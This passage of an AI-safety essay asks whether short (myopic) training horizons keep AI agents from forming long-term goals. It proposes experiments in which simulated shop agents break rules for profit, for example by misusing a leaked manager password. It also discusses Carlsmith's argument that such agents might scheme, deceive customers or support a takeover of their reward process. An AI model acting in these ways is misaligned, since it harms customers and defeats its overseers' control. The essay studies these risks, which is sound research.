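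During the year, each copy would come across chances to break a rule for the sake of profit. Some would be easy, such as using a manager's password that someone had left in a file to approve an order. Others would take weeks of preparation. Comparing the ten-minute copy with the three-month copy would then help to show which side is right:

| Explanation | Easy chances | Chances that need weeks of preparation |
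|---|---|---|
| The instruction undoes myopic training | Both copies take them equally often | Both copies take them equally often |
| The ten-minute copy lacks the skill | Both copies take them equally often | The ten-minute copy tries but usually fails |
| The ten-minute copy lacks the drive | The ten-minute copy takes them less often | The ten-minute copy rarely tries |

The researchers should also repeat the test with an instruction that covers only today's sales. If the ten-minute copy broke as many rules when pursuing today's sales as when pursuing the year's profit, the distant goal would not have caused the misconduct. Varying the wording would also be useful, because the wording greatly changed the behaviour of the simulated fund managers.

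The test would need many more runs than the five that Vending-Bench 2 uses to score a model. Researchers would need about 200 simulated years for each copy to reliably distinguish one that breaks a rule in 10 percent of years from one that does so in 20 percent.

Training the copies can take little compute if the model is small. Training all four command-line agents took about 118 hours in total on four graphics processors, although reinforcement learning over simulated months would take more compute. Finding a suitable model is harder, because it must be good enough to run a business for a year, which most of the agents in AutoVend struggled to do, and must not already have had long-horizon training. Few people outside the large AI companies are likely to have access to such a model.

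## Whether developers will keep training horizons short

Myopic training protects people only while developers keep using it. A company that trains its office agent on ten-minute tasks this year could switch to week-long tasks next year if customers wanted the agent to handle bigger jobs. There is little public evidence about the training horizons companies use today, and the best-known figures on long tasks don't measure them.

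### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that the tasks it was using at the time could not support reliable estimates above 16 hours.

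Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and times people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. A curve of this kind has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b · ln t − a))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and METR chooses a and b to fit the results. The 50 percent horizon is e^(a/b), the value of t at which the formula's exponent is zero. The 80 percent horizon is shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter as long, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of four hours.

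The training horizon doesn't appear in this calculation. A model could reach 16 hours after training on week-long projects, or on ten-minute tasks whose skills carried over. The 16 hours don't measure how long the agent works, so if it finishes the job in 20 minutes, a training episode containing the whole job would last 20 minutes. Developers can also lengthen the task horizon without training. According to *The Horizon Gap*, the same model completes measurably longer tasks when it has better software to manage its memory, tools and retries.

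METR's early results showed the horizon doubling about every four months. At that rate, 16 hours would become a 2,000-hour working year after seven doublings, or about 28 months. But there are reasons to distrust this extrapolation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's figures suggest.

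METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Running a shop for a year also depends heavily on judgement, so a long time horizon on software tasks may overstate how ready an agent is for the job.

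### What published training methods show

The largest AI companies seem to disclose little about the length of their training episodes. Outside assessors may see more than they can publish. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, not about training horizons, but details of agent training could be just as valuable to a competitor.

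*KLong* describes training an open model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce AI research from published papers. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, and the paper calls reinforcement learning on complete attempts infeasible. The model first learned to imitate long recordings of Claude 4.5 Sonnet doing this work. It was then trained with reinforcement learning in stages, as the time limit on each attempt rose from two hours to four and then six.

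| Training so far | Average score on reproducing papers |
|---|---|
| General imitation only | 38.63 |
| Plus imitation of long recordings | 55.92 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, four-hour limit | 58.65 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, six-hour limit | 62.59 |

The score rose each time the team extended the limit, but each stage also added training, so the longer limits may not explain the whole increase.

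KLong also shows that we can infer little about an agent's training from how long it works. After imitating the long recordings, and before any reinforcement learning, the model worked an average of 8.9 hours per task, up from 1.5. The training software scored each imitated action separately, which is a training horizon of one step. However, the team had first filtered the recordings by the finished work's score, so results hours later influenced which actions the model learned to copy.

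The reinforcement learning stages are also hard to classify. The team split each attempt into overlapping pieces and gave each piece a reward. Their formulas don't specify whether an early action gets credit for the final code or only for the code at the end of its own piece. The training horizon within an attempt was therefore at most six hours, and it may have been shorter.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, limited turns instead of hours. They rewarded each attempt once, at the end, and counted that reward towards every action, so the turn limit was also the training horizon. On tasks that required searching for information, agents limited to ten turns from the start improved quickly, but then their performance collapsed. Agents limited to five turns learned steadily but stopped improving. Raising the limit in stages gave the best results. A small model scored 38.25 when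 trained this way and 34.00 when trained without the stages.

Both projects used a short horizon to prepare the agent for a longer one. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) instead adjusts the horizon automatically to save computing power. In one test, it cut the text that agents produced per training step by up to 25 percent during the phase that used the most computing power. Developers can clearly control the horizon, and shortening it sometimes saves money, but a developer who shortens it only for that reason will presumably lengthen it again when longer episodes are worth the cost.

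### What pushes horizons up and what holds them down

Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), predicts demand for agents that aren't myopic, because people have long-term objectives and will want help with long-term tasks such as running factories. People could make the long-term decisions themselves and give the agent short jobs, as Barak and Edelman recommend. But every decision left to a person takes time, and a competitor could sell an agent that makes the decisions itself.

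Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) say in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that myopic training need not hurt performance over short periods, but that a naive version might produce agents "incapable of long-term planning", which would rule out many uses that people want. They suggest adding an overseer's approval, as MONA does, but say that more experiments are needed to find out whether such methods can be competitive.

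The main reason for developers to keep training horizons short is that long episodes slow down learning. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the shop agent for a year and then updates the model on their profits. It gets 1,000 results but only one round of learning, because the improved agent has to run for another year before the company can improve it again. A hundred rounds would take a century, compared with about 17 hours for ten-minute episodes.

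Agents also learn less from each attempt when episodes are long. *The Horizon Gap* finds that researchers have responded by rewarding individual steps, which makes training myopic only if later rewards don't count towards earlier actions.

These obstacles make a year of real time impractical as a training horizon, but they don't rule out a day or a week. They also matter much less in simulation, where a year of shopkeeping might take a few hours. An agent that learned from the profits of simulated years would have a one-year training horizon in the sense that matters for its goals, even if each episode took only hours to run. Its skill with real customers would depend on how closely the simulated ones resembled them.

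According to Carlsmith, if developers did use month-long episodes, a model that cared only about its reward in the episode would have a reason to support a takeover of the reward process that paid off within the month. But the training still could not directly punish a model for neglecting the year five trillion, any more than five-minute training could. He thinks longer episodes make goals with no time limit somewhat more likely, mainly because of the habits of thought they encourage. He puts less weight on simplicity, because he doubts that "five minutes" is a meaningfully simpler limit for a model to learn than "a month".

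### Rewarding work for its promise

A company that can't wait a year for results can compromise by rewarding work straight away if graders think it will help long-run profit, an example Carlsmith gives. The graders can also use real results, such as the first week's sales, as long as the wait is convenient.

MONA uses similar judgements to avoid rewarding distant schemes, but this company wants the agent to care about next year's profit for its own sake. As Carlsmith points out, this amounts to deliberately causing goal misgeneralization, because the reward depends only on results within the episode while the company hopes the agent will learn to want something beyond it.

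The agent might instead learn to aim at the graders' assessments. Carlsmith compares it to an employee whose supervisor is hard to manipulate and good at judging which work will bring long-term profit. The employee may get the best reviews by working for the profit itself, since he then spends no time thinking about his supervisor. Good grading therefore makes the company's plan more likely to succeed, and if it does, the agent has a beyond-episode goal.

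A company could truthfully report that none of its episodes lasted more than ten minutes and still be training for long-term goals, because graders can judge ten minutes of work by its likely effect over three years.

Carlsmith also suspects that these judgements would be "noisier" than rewards based on real consequences, making it harder to control which long-term goal the agent learns. For example, a company might want an agent that seeks profit honestly, and rely on that honesty to prevent scheming. Suppose one version of the shop agent has this goal, and another would mislead customers whenever they were unlikely to find out within a year. If both write the same helpful reply today, they get the same score. A reward based on what happened over the next three years could include the refunds and lawsuits, so the two versions would get different scores.

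Calling this problem "noise" may understate it. Averaging over 10,000 independent episodes reduces a random error of about 2 points in a grader's scores to about 0.02, but it won't help if she can't tell honest profit from dishonest profit.

Real results have weaknesses too. A year's profit depends partly on the weather and the economy, and a company can collect only a few such results. Profit also leaves out harm that costs the shop nothing, such as pollution downstream from a supplier, unless somebody measures it. Carlsmith's comparison is strongest when the company could observe all the important consequences by waiting. He presents it as plausible, not as an experimental finding.

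### Whether a short-horizon developer could compete

The case for keeping training horizons short is strongest for work that people can check soon after the agent does it. This includes much of the safety research that Carlsmith thinks needs no long-term goals. He expects the critical period for this research to be worryingly brief, so many-year projects would be of limited use. People could think about the long-term effects of a proposal themselves instead of relying on the agent to care about them.

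Some of Carlsmith's critics believe that safety will require an ambitious, long-term project that people can't carry out without a powerful long-term optimiser. He gives this less weight, and his example of the billion-dollar plan is meant to show why. METR's recent results raise a more immediate problem. Designing a test of an AI system is a short task of roughly the kind he has in mind, but it seems to require judgement that today's agents lack.

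Short-horizon agents could also be parts of a larger system. Leike and colleagues suggest that myopic agents might be enough where people can easily tell which actions helped, and that they might serve as components of iterated amplification, which answers hard questions by combining answers to easier ones. Shah and colleagues discuss limiting agents to well-defined jobs with fixed resources. They argue that this may lose little value, because work such as curing diseases takes great expertise but rarely full autonomy. They also expect some resistance from users, who would have more to supervise.

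KLong gives a rough idea of how much performance a developer might lose in one kind of work by keeping training horizons short. About 72 percent of its improvement came from imitating long recordings, before any reinforcement learning with time limits. By then it already scored higher than GPT-5 in high-effort thinking mode, which got 52.31 on the same test. A developer who stopped there would have had a good product, though a competitor who continued with reinforcement learning could have advertised another 6.67 points. But the recordings came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose own training may have had a long horizon, so the developer would still depend on a rival's training, as a company that used distillation might.

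The shop agent's developer would probably lose more by keeping training horizons short, because its customers want results that nobody can check the same afternoon. Carlsmith considers it a fair objection to his view that short-horizon methods might not be competitive, and he thinks people may well train AI systems with long-term goals even if safety research doesn't need them.

### The lack of a public commitment

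No major AI company appears to have said publicly that it limits training horizons for safety. This is weak evidence that none does, since a company could have an internal limit or have mentioned one in a little-read technical document. Google DeepMind comes closest, because its researchers developed MONA and recommend further work on it. But Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory and don't commit the company to training its commercial agents this way. They also argue for shared safety standards to keep competition from weakening precautions. A company could more easily accept a limit on training horizons if its rivals had to do the same.

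Such a limit would need careful wording. A ban on episodes longer than an hour would still allow training on a simulated year that runs in 50 minutes, on recordings chosen for their results a month later, or on scores from graders who reward work for its promise over three years. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* suggests that myopia may be easier to produce and check than other properties of an AI system's goals, because it is fairly coarse. An inspector could at least check the training itself if they could see how the company calculates rewards, selects data and instructs graders.
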